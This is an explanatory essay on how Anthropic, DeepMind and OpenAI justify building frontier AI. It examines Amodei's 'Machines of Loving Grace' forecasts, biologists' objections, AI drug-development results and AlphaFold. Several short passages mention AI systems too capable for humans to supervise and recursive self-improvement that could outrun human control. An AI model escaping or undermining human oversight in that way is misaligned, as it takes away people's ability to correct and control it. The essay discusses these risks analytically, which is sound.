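# How safety-focused AI labs use visions of AI's benefits to justify building frontier AI

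## Safety-focused labs and the argument they make for building

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build it, and some of them warn that it could lead to catastrophe. A safety-focused lab is a company that builds frontier AI and presents reducing its dangers as a main reason for existing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest example. Google DeepMind is an older example, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started out with similar commitments.

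These companies defend their work partly by describing how AI could improve health, advance science, reduce poverty and promote freedom. A benefit vision is a developer's detailed public account of such benefits. The best known is "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in October 2024. The benefits alone don't justify a particular company building AI, especially one that fears the consequences, so the labs also rely on claims about their competitors, their own influence and their need for money.

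### The three labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and the safety of highly capable AI was among their concerns. Google bought the company in 2014 and later merged it with another Google research group to form Google DeepMind. Its leaders justify building AI mainly by what it can do for science.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its 2018 Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all. OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting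 it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The offer did not cover careless projects, and the Charter did not say how to judge which projects qualified.

OpenAI's more recent statements leave out the offer. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The closest it comes to the old clause is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before proceeding. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That is a fair reading of the new priorities, though Altman's text neither mentions nor revokes the Charter. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped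 the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company.

Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and, according to his website, led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Lawfare reports that he left because he feared OpenAI did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company with a legal duty to balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose.

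Amodei trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up medical research, as he recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The risks then made him doubt whether he should work in the field at all. He resolved that doubt when he concluded that the risk depends heavily on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it, rather than being fixed.

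### What Anthropic argued in 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) was the company's first long public defence of this position. The company wrote that AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade. Its main evidence was the scaling laws, a set of findings that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computation and data. Several of Anthropic's founders had helped to establish these laws in 2019. The company estimated that the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had come mostly from a 250-fold increase in computation, and that developers might increase computation about another 1,000-fold over the following five years.

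Anthropic used such trends to estimate a probability of more than 10 percent that it would develop broadly human-level AI within ten years. That is a modest probability on which to base a comparison with the industrial revolution, but the company's argument required only that the possibility be too likely to dismiss. Anthropic admitted that it relied on intuition to infer capability from computation, and that working on AI might have biased its judgment.

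Anthropic named two sources of danger. The technical danger was that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. People supervising an AI much more competent than themselves would be like a chess novice, who can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The social danger was that rapid progress could disrupt employment, economies and the balance of power within and between countries, and that competitive races could push companies or governments to deploy systems they had no good reason to trust.

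None of this yet explains why a worried company should build the systems in question. Anthropic's answer was that safety research needs them, and it gave four reasons:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own behaviour according to written principles.
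- Researchers need to see how safety methods and model properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic believes that a lab must develop a model itself to study the model's inner workings or how training changes it, and that renting access to another company's model is not enough. OpenAI made a related claim in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, writing that its best safety work had come from its most capable models.

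The four reasons are plausible but vary in strength. Studying a property that only large models have seems to require a large model. But the argument establishes only that somebody careful needs access to frontier models from the inside, which a public laboratory or a team of outside scientists working within another company could in principle have. In 2023, Anthropic called for an institution that could work with large models and put safety first, but it did not argue that such an institution had to sell products.

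Anthropic also acknowledged that safety-motivated research could hasten the arrival of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. It offered its early conduct as an example of how to balance these risks. It generally did not publish research that made models more capable. After training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, it used the model for safety research and released it only once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

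The strength of the case for building also depended on how difficult AI safety turned out to be. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it, and Anthropic expected to contribute most in these scenarios. In pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic's role would be to gather evidence of this, warn others and help direct the world's efforts towards preventing the development of dangerous AI. Because the warning signs might be sudden and hard to spot, the company wrote that it should assume the pessimistic scenario was still possible until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

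Benefits play a small part in this argument. In 2023, Anthropic justified having a frontier lab almost entirely by the safety research the lab could do, though it also mentioned useful applications and the need to share AI's gains widely. A detailed description of a better world followed a year and a half later.

### The argument step by step

Put together from Anthropic's documents and Amodei's essays, the case for building has five premises and a conclusion:

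1. Advanced AI could bring very large benefits.
2. It could also be catastrophic.
3. Others will build it anyway.
4. A careful lab at the frontier lowers the danger.
5. Staying at the frontier requires commercial success.
6. So a careful lab should build frontier AI.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants its models to have, gives the most compact version of the middle of this argument. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". It says that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, but that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to less careful developers. The document then adds premise 5, which was missing in 2023: commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry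 norms.

"Powerful AI" here has the definition that Amodei gave in a 2024 essay and repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). It is a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He uses the same definition for the benefits and the risks, so premises 1 and 2 concern a single technology, and nobody can accept the benefits while dismissing the risks as those of a different kind of AI.

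A vision of AI's benefits directly supports premise 1. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. That is a reason to want powerful AI to exist, but the argument that Anthropic should build it also needs premises 3, 4 and 5. Any of these could be false even if the benefits are as large as promised.

If others would not build powerful AI, or if governments could stop them, a careful lab that goes ahead creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. Amodei writes in the same essay that not building either deprives humanity of the benefits, if nobody builds, or places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers, if somebody else does. In practice he relies more on the second possibility. In his November 2026 essay he calls a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, and he puts the danger of authoritarian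 states getting there first at the top of his reasons. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in January 2026 that Amodei rules out doing very much about the race by declaring that others will go ahead regardless. That prediction is hard to test because the companies making it are among the competitors it describes.

Premise 4 is about the difference between what happens if a lab builds and what would have happened if it had not. Amodei accepts this standard, as he wanted Anthropic to lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world without the company. Making its own models safer would not be enough, since a rival's model could still cause the catastrophe. He therefore relies on a "race to the top", Anthropic's claim that a successful careful lab pushes its rivals to adopt safer practices. He also grants that being ahead speeds up the whole field.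 Premise 4 is true only if the gain in safety outweighs the harm from this acceleration.

The argument for building also requires that care be enough to make AI safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), Mowshowitz argued that Amodei *has* to believe good operations and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate. If he is right, a rival that matched them would not be safe either. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

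If the leading AI project is already careful, a second careful lab close behind it adds little safety and a good deal of competitive pressure. OpenAI's 2018 Charter therefore promised that OpenAI would stop competing in that situation. Anthropic's "calculated bet" contains no such provision. It assumes that if Anthropic held back, developers less focused on safety would take its place.

Premise 5 gives a safety-focused lab a reason to run a business. Without it, a careful lab could fund itself with grants and keep its models in-house, much as Anthropic briefly did in 2022. The premise makes revenue a means to safety, so decisions that look purely commercial can also be justified on safety grounds. It is believable, given what frontier models cost to train, but it is also the premise that the company has the strongest financial interest in believing.

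Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only if one also judges that the remaining risk is worth taking. The vision of AI's benefits also affects this judgment, because readers may accept more risk when the promised good is larger.

### Amodei's essays from 2024 to 2026

Amodei has developed the argument in public over two years, and only the first of these pieces is mainly about benefits:

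- **October 2024:** "Machines of Loving Grace", on how AI could change the world for the better.
- **January 2025:** "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", on a Chinese competitor and US restrictions on chip sales.
- **April 2025:** "The Urgency of Interpretability", on the need to understand how AI models work inside.
- **January 2026:** "The Adolescence of Technology", on the risks of powerful AI.
- **June 2026:** an essay in which Amodei takes up five policy areas, from public safety and taxation to geopolitics.
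- **September 2026:** "We Must Pace the Frontier", a three-step plan for slowing the growth of AI capabilities.
- **November 2026:** "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", an outline for legislation and a list of voluntary steps by Anthropic.

Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of doomerism and regulatory capture, and he has had to answer both charges. Doomerism is a usually hostile label for the belief that AI will probably or certainly end in catastrophe. Amodei uses the word himself, and also applies it to a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk that he wants to avoid. Regulatory capture is when a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for example by burdening rivals.

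Amodei's two latest essays respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. He believes this process has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026 and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He now argues for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He still rejects a pause, which would halt the development of more capable frontier models, usually under an agreement that governments coordinate and enforce.

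## What "Machines of Loving Grace" promises and how it gets there

The first premise in the case for building frontier AI is that advanced AI could bring very large benefits, and *Machines of Loving Grace* is its fullest defence. Amodei wrote the essay partly because he and Anthropic talk so much about risk that people sometimes took him for a "doomer". He replied that he focuses on the risks because they are the only obstacle to a fundamentally positive future. He thinks most people underestimate both how good and how bad AI could be.

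Amodei gave four reasons for having said little about AI's benefits before. First, he thought market forces would bring about many of them anyway, whereas people's actions could greatly change the risks. If so, many of the benefits would arrive even without Anthropic. Second, he worried that AI companies that praise their own technology come across as propagandists. Third, he disliked the grandiosity of AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Fourth, he wanted to avoid the "sci-fi" baggage of uploaded minds and space exploration, which makes people take such claims less seriously. He still wrote the essay because he thought people needed hope as well as fear to motivate them.

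### How intelligence turns into progress

The forecasts cover the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. In 2024 Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* put it a year or two away if the scaling laws continued to hold. On that schedule, the five-to-ten-year mark would fall between about 2032 and 2038.

Amodei does not think that millions of fast, brilliant AI scientists would transform the world overnight, because experiments and construction take time. He also rejects the opposite view, that practical obstacles would leave extra intelligence with little to do. To find out what lies between, he borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, which is how much output rises when one input increases and the others stay fixed. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes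 to ask about "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way: how much does being smarter help with a task, and what holds the task back once intelligence is plentiful? He lists five such limits:

- The physical world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
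- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly.
- People impose constraints, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials, and are slow to change their habits.
- Physical laws are absolute.

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back heavily in the short run. He expects most of them to loosen later as AI finds ways around them, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces an animal experiment.

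Biology is his main case. He imagines AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs robots or human staff and invents new methods, rather than a tool for analysing other people's data. He argues that most progress in biology comes from a tiny number of discoveries, usually ways to measure or alter living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He guesses that about one such discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that AI could make them at least ten times as frequent. He cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as a proof of principle, though he grants that it is a narrow tool.

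Amodei argues that more intelligence would produce more of these discoveries, partly because the same few researchers often make several of them, which looks more like skill than luck. Many also came years later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Small and neglected projects produced many of the successes, so money was probably not decisive. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at the same time.

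This is suggestive evidence from someone who has worked in the field, but part of it counts against his argument. Amodei also mentions that a lack of support from other scientists delayed some discoveries by many years, and he gives the mRNA vaccines as an example. Somebody had already had the idea for those vaccines, but other people were unwilling to back it, and that unwillingness belongs on his list of human constraints.

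The tenfold rate leads to his central forecast, that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

### What one slow step does to a tenfold speed-up

Fifty years of progress in five and 100 years in ten are both tenfold speed-ups. Suppose AI cannot shorten a fraction *f* of the time a project takes, and makes the rest *s* times faster. The overall speed-up is then 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*), which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If half of the time is fixed, the project can never go more than twice as fast, however large *s* is. A tenfold speed-up requires the fixed part to be less than a tenth of the original time.

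Drug development shows how demanding this is. Santoro (2026), writing for the website ProMarket, says it has traditionally taken four to six years to get from choosing a biological target to having a candidate drug ready for safety tests. Amodei says it takes seven to eight years for a candidate to get through the regulatory pipeline. The midpoints of these ranges add up to 12.5 years.

| Scenario | Discovery (years) | Trials and approval (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
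|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 1 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Discovery ten times faster, trials and approval in one year | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 8.3 |

If discovery took half a year, trials and approval would have to take nine months to achieve the full tenfold speedup. Amodei says the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 took nine months.

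Amodei saw this problem in 2024 and answered that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it is worth taking. A drug with a large effect can be tested on fewer patients and approved faster. Amodei thought that even the vaccines should have taken only about two months, and he considered a delay of about a year per drug compatible with his forecast.

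Amodei also relies on running many projects in parallel, which increases the number of new drugs but does not bring the first one sooner. If trials and approval still took seven and a half years, a drug would have to enter trials within two and a half years of powerful AI's arrival to reach patients inside the ten-year window. Researchers would have time for one full round of learning from patients, although Amodei assumes that a drug will need "a few tries". A total of 1.5 years per drug would allow six rounds. Cancer looks harder still, since *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases of trials, which is longer than the whole forecast period.

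### The forecasts in the five areas

Amodei is most confident about laboratory science and least confident about human institutions. The table lists his main forecasts for the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

| Area | Forecast | How firmly he puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Medicine can prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious disease | Expects it; "not radical to imagine" |
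| Health | Cancer deaths and new cases fall by 95 percent or more | "Seem possible"; some rare cancers may persist |
| Health | Embryo screening prevents most genetic disease, and gene editing cures most of it in living people | Screening "likely"; editing "may" |
| Health | Simple measures prevent Alzheimer's disease | A "good chance" eventually; existing damage may be hard to reverse |
| Health | The human lifespan doubles to 150 years | On trend, though it "might seem radical" |
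| Mental health | Doctors can cure or prevent most mental illness | Probable, though he is not an expert in psychiatric disease |
| Mental health | Treatment for conditions rooted in brain structure, such as psychopathy | "Very uncertain", but instinctively optimistic |
| Poverty | About half of AI's health benefits reach even the poorest countries | A reasonable timeline; his most hopeful forecast in this area |
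| Poverty | Developing economies grow by 20 percent a year | A "dream scenario" that will not happen by default |
| Governance | Liberal democracy wins out around the world | Hopes for it; "perhaps not even likely" |
| Governance | AI makes courts fairer and public services better | "Somewhat vague" ideas that may be unrealistic |
| Work and meaning | People find purpose in a world where AI does everything better | Confident |
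| Work and meaning | A new economic system supports people whose work has no market value | No clear answer |

Several of the health forecasts extend past trends. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades, and infers that humanity is on track to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that pace, the death rate would fall by about 87 percent in 100 years. The 95 percent reduction he forecasts would take almost 150, so it requires more than a compressed century. He also extrapolates from the rise in life expectancy from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. He concedes that this gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, while the next would have to come from slowing ageing. He adds in a footnote that it might be impossible to tell within ten years whether lifespans had doubled.

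He reuses the tenfold ratio for mental health because neuroscience also advances through new tools for measurement and intervention. He thinks research into how artificial neural networks compute could help explain brains.

Amodei is less confident about poverty, because AI can do less about corruption, weak institutions and people's suspicion of treatments. He is encouraged by the eradication of smallpox and by several East Asian economies that grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century. In his dream scenario, AI-assisted economic policy contributes 10 percentage points of annual growth and the spread of new technology another 10. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current output per person within 5 to 10 years. Before allowing for population growth, 20 percent annual growth would raise the region's output from the $2,000 per person he gives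 to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and only the ten-year figure is near China's level.

Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy and peace as he expects it to favour health. It could help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. His hopes depend on a coalition of democracies that secures the AI supply chain, scales up quickly and denies chips to its adversaries. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. This part of his vision gives democracies, at least, a reason to build AI quickly.

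His section on work and meaning is the shortest, which he attributes to a lack of clear answers. He believes that people draw meaning mostly from relationships and enjoy many things they aren't the best at. He expects people to stay employed in the short term, because when AI can do 90 percent of a job, they become more productive at the other 10 percent. In the long run, he thinks AI will be so capable and cheap that the present economy will no longer make sense, and that a universal basic income might then be a small part of the solution.

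All of this describes a world in which everything goes right with AI. Amodei gives no probability for that world and writes that he does not know if it is realistic. He also assumes in the later sections that the earlier forecasts have come true, so the whole picture is less likely than any one part of it. This is a reasonable way to describe a goal, but readers have to supply their own estimate of the odds to weigh these benefits against the risk of catastrophe.

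### Objections from biology and medicine

Biologists have mostly objected to the timetable. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to the essay, McCarty argued that many of the bottlenecks in biology are physical rather than computational. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a step in nearly all molecular biology, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Experiments also fail for reasons that are hard to guess. One London laboratory spent six months on a failing project before discovering that a rubber gasket was leaking a chemical into its cell cultures.

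McCarty's deeper worry is how much biologists don't know. They cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, and they don't know what hundreds of that bacterium's own genes do. When researchers deleted the gene for an important protein in mice, about 40 percent of the animals died soon after birth and the rest appeared normal. An AI that learns from existing data will have the same gaps in its knowledge. McCarty agrees that AI will speed up biology, but he thinks scientists must first make experiments faster and cheaper and improve their measurements.

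McCarty and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Both list slow experiments and poor data as the main obstacles, and Amodei's virtual biologist would work on removing them. McCarty's remedies include faster-growing bacteria and cheaper DNA, which more intelligence could plausibly help to develop. His objection is strongest for the start of the forecast period, before the better tools and data would be available.

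Clinical trials are a harder obstacle. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replied that he had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. AI may well raise the chance of success, as about 90 percent of drugs that enter trials now fail. But recruiting patients, satisfying regulators and waiting for a disease to run its course take time no matter how good the drug is.

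Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, and almost 84 percent of its final-stage trials succeed, compared with about 58 percent across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Good drug candidates did not make these trials fast or cheap, and investors put their money elsewhere.

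The example does not fully refute Amodei, because a trial of a drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need far fewer of them to show a benefit, and so could be smaller or shorter. Teslo's argument is stronger when the outcome is decades away. No trial could show within two years that a pill taken at 50 prevents dementia at 75, however large the effect. Researchers would need a surrogate endpoint, an early biological sign that reliably predicts the later outcome. Two of Amodei's boldest forecasts, the prevention of Alzheimer's and the doubling of the lifespan, depend on finding such signs, and he acknowledged the need for reliable markers of ageing.

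Teslo also argues that slow trials hold back the AI that is supposed to make them faster, because AI needs data from human trials to predict what will work in people. She recommends copying Australia, where an ethics committee can approve most early trials and the regulator only has to be notified. According to informal interviews with industry leaders, trial sites there can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as in the United States.

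### Amodei's 2026 proposals for drug approval

By June 2026, Amodei was asking governments to reform drug approval. He still expected drugs with large effects to move faster under the existing rules. But the approval system is designed on the assumption that candidate drugs are often ineffective or unsafe, and he warned that AI would "jam or overload" it without reform. In medicine, unlike in AI, he worried more about regulation slowing progress than about it missing important risks.

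He proposed that agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI methods in place of slow experiments. They could then adopt each method as soon as it works. His candidates include:

- computer models of how a drug moves through the body and acts on it;
- predictions of toxicity that replace tests in several animal species;
- better dose selection, so that trials need to test fewer doses;
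- synthetic control arms, in which data and modelling stand in for some of the patients who would not receive the drug;
- surrogate endpoints, above all for ageing and diseases of the nervous system.

He also asked for more flexible forms of accelerated approval, and for democracies to harmonise their approval rules.

This is a partial concession to the critics. Amodei had complained about bureaucracy in 2024 too, but then he expected trials to speed up mainly because the drugs would be better. Two years later he treated the benefits as also depending on government agencies, and he opened the same essay by describing how slowly policy moves. The record on surrogate endpoints supports his worry. Teslo reports that it took 12 years to qualify bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials, which she blames on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque regulatory process rather than scientific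 difficulty.

Some of the proposals would also save less time than they might seem to. A synthetic control arm cuts the number of patients a trial has to recruit, but doctors must still follow the treated patients for as long as the disease takes to respond.

### What AI has done for drug development so far

The record of today's drug-discovery software can show which steps speed up when drug design improves. It cannot confirm or refute the essay's forecasts, because the software is far less capable than the virtual biologist the essay describes.

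The earliest step has sped up. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, went from target to preclinical candidate in 18 months. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) gives the usual time as three to four years, and Santoro gives four to six, so rentosertib was two to four times as fast. In a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity improved with the dose, which is promising but needs a larger study. Investors have put large sums into this kind of work. According to BioSpace's *Summit's rejection, Isomorphic's record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer's in the spotlight*, Alphabet's drug-design company Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November 2026 without having tested a drug in people or announced which drugs it is developing.

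Results in patients are more mixed. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, Phase II trials give the first real indication of whether it works, and Phase III trials confirm this in many patients. The most cited figures come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, which *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises. Of the 24 AI-discovered drugs with Phase I results, 21 succeeded, well above the historical rate of 40 to 65 percent. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, concludes that AI is good at designing well-behaved molecules but does not yet help predict whether acting on a given target will treat the disease.

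Even the Phase I result is open to doubt. Bender and colleagues, whose objection appears in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, point out that most AI programs work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supplied many of the results themselves. Ten trials are also too few to establish the Phase II success rate, since four successes out of ten are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 12 to 74 percent.

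The choice of baseline also matters. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports the same 40 percent in Phase II as an improvement, because the current industry average is 29 percent. The research institute of the health-data company IQVIA made a fairer comparison, matching AI-enabled programs at small drug companies with other programs at companies of the same kind and size. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that the AI-enabled programs had a Phase I success rate of 75 percent, substantially higher than that of their peers, and did about as well as them in Phase II. The sample was again small. But if AI had only been pushing weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II. Since the Phase II rate was about the same, a larger share of the drugs entering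 trials got through both phases.

That kind of gain can be valuable even if it isn't fast. Santoro cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI roughly doubles a drug's chance of getting from first trial to market, from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent. The estimate assumes the usual success rates in Phase III, where AI-designed drugs had almost no track record.

AI-designed drugs are now starting to build a track record. In June 2026, BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reported that zasocitinib had completely cleared the skin of more than 35 percent of patients after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate for the rival pill. Takeda has since announced that the FDA accepted its application, with a decision due in early 2027. The drug acts on the same protein as the rival pill, so it is a success for molecular design rather than new biology.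 Other programs have failed on efficacy. Recursion, one of the field's best-known companies, dropped its lead AI-discovered drug in 2025 after early signs that it worked did not hold up.

The fastest recent case is Mprosevir, a pill for mild to moderate COVID-19 that Chinese regulators have conditionally approved. *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, says the drug took three and a half years from the discovery of the candidate to the end of its trials. AI narrowed more than 100 molecules to nine within days. COVID-19 also runs its course quickly, so researchers could soon see whether the pill worked, which they will not be able to do with drugs against ageing or Alzheimer's.

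Roland reports that total development time across the industry grew in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, while overall success rates did not change. He attributes the increase to longer trials, in which recruiting patients was a major factor, and to longer gaps between trials.

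## DeepMind's mission and what AlphaFold proves

AlphaFold, Amodei's proof of principle for AI-driven biology, came from another company, Google DeepMind. It is the best-documented scientific benefit that any of the three labs has produced, and it matters even more to DeepMind's case for building AI than to Amodei's. But AlphaFold is a specialised system, while DeepMind set out to build a general intelligence and then apply it to science.

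### "Solve intelligence"

Hassabis has described DeepMind's mission in nearly the same words for more than a decade: to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Soon after Google bought the company in 2014, International Business Times UK reported that he compared the mission to the Apollo programme and planned to achieve it with general-purpose learning machines. EA Forum's *DeepMind* cites a February 2016 profile in *The Observer* for similar wording, and Hassabis used it again when he told Fortune why he had started the company. Google DeepMind is more modest on its YouTube channel, where it says that "by solving this one thing" it could help people solve thousands of problems.

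The mission assumes that intelligence is a single capability that developers can build once and then apply to any science. It also assumes that a shortage of intelligence is the main thing holding the sciences back. Amodei is more cautious on this point and lists limits on what intelligence can do.

Hassabis still holds to the plan. In an interview that Versolexis transcribed, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind and saw a "very good chance" of it within five years. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, told Reuters (2025) that Hassabis typically responds, "Why not solve everything?" Introducing their published conversation, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Manyika said that what Hassabis ultimately wants from AI is answers to scientific problems, including the most fundamental questions about the universe.

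In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round* quotes him as saying that he wanted to help "steward this technology safely into the world, for the benefit of everyone". He supports pacing AI development, and he still runs Isomorphic Labs, which is trying to build on AlphaFold's success to develop medicines.

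### The protein-structure problem

Proteins carry out most of the functions of a cell. Each is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard types. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape is much harder. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and infer the shape from the pattern the rays make.

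In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) estimate that determining one protein structure experimentally can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Researchers have published about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s. They know the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins, so they have experimental structures for fewer than one in a thousand.

Scientists therefore tried to compute the shape from the sequence, but they could not check every possibility. A chain of 100 amino acids could fold in about 10⁴⁷ ways, and a protein that tried 10¹³ of them every second would need 10³⁴ seconds to try them all. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, add that no method of scoring candidate shapes was accurate enough to distinguish the right one from the many that scored almost as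 well.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, avoids this search by using information from evolution. In outline, it works like this:

1. The system searches databases for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up with the protein in question.
2. A neural network looks for positions in the chain that tend to change together. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often requires a matching mutation in the other to keep the shape stable.
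3. From these patterns, the network estimates how every pair of amino acids is positioned relative to each other. It refines the estimates by going back and forth between the pairs and the aligned sequences.
4. Another part of the network turns the estimates into three-dimensional coordinates. The system then feeds the result back through the network several times to improve it.
5. Each amino acid receives a confidence score from 0 to 100, which tells users how far to trust that part of the prediction.

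DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein sequences, experimental structures and the model's own most confident predictions for proteins whose structures were unknown. AlphaFold can also use the known structure of a related protein as a template, but its developers found that it did nearly as well without one. That made it useful for proteins with no solved relatives, where earlier methods had been weakest.

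### The CASP14 contest and the free database

Since 1994, researchers have run a contest called CASP every two years. Teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score is the average of four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, after the assessors have aligned the prediction as closely as possible with the experimental structure. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom. A prediction with 60, 85, 95 and 100 percent of its amino acids within these distances would score 85. Assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy.

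According to Hill and Stein, the winning teams' average score rarely exceeded 40 through 2016. The first version of AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in the 2020 contest, CASP14. John Moult, who founded CASP, said that "in some sense" the problem was solved.

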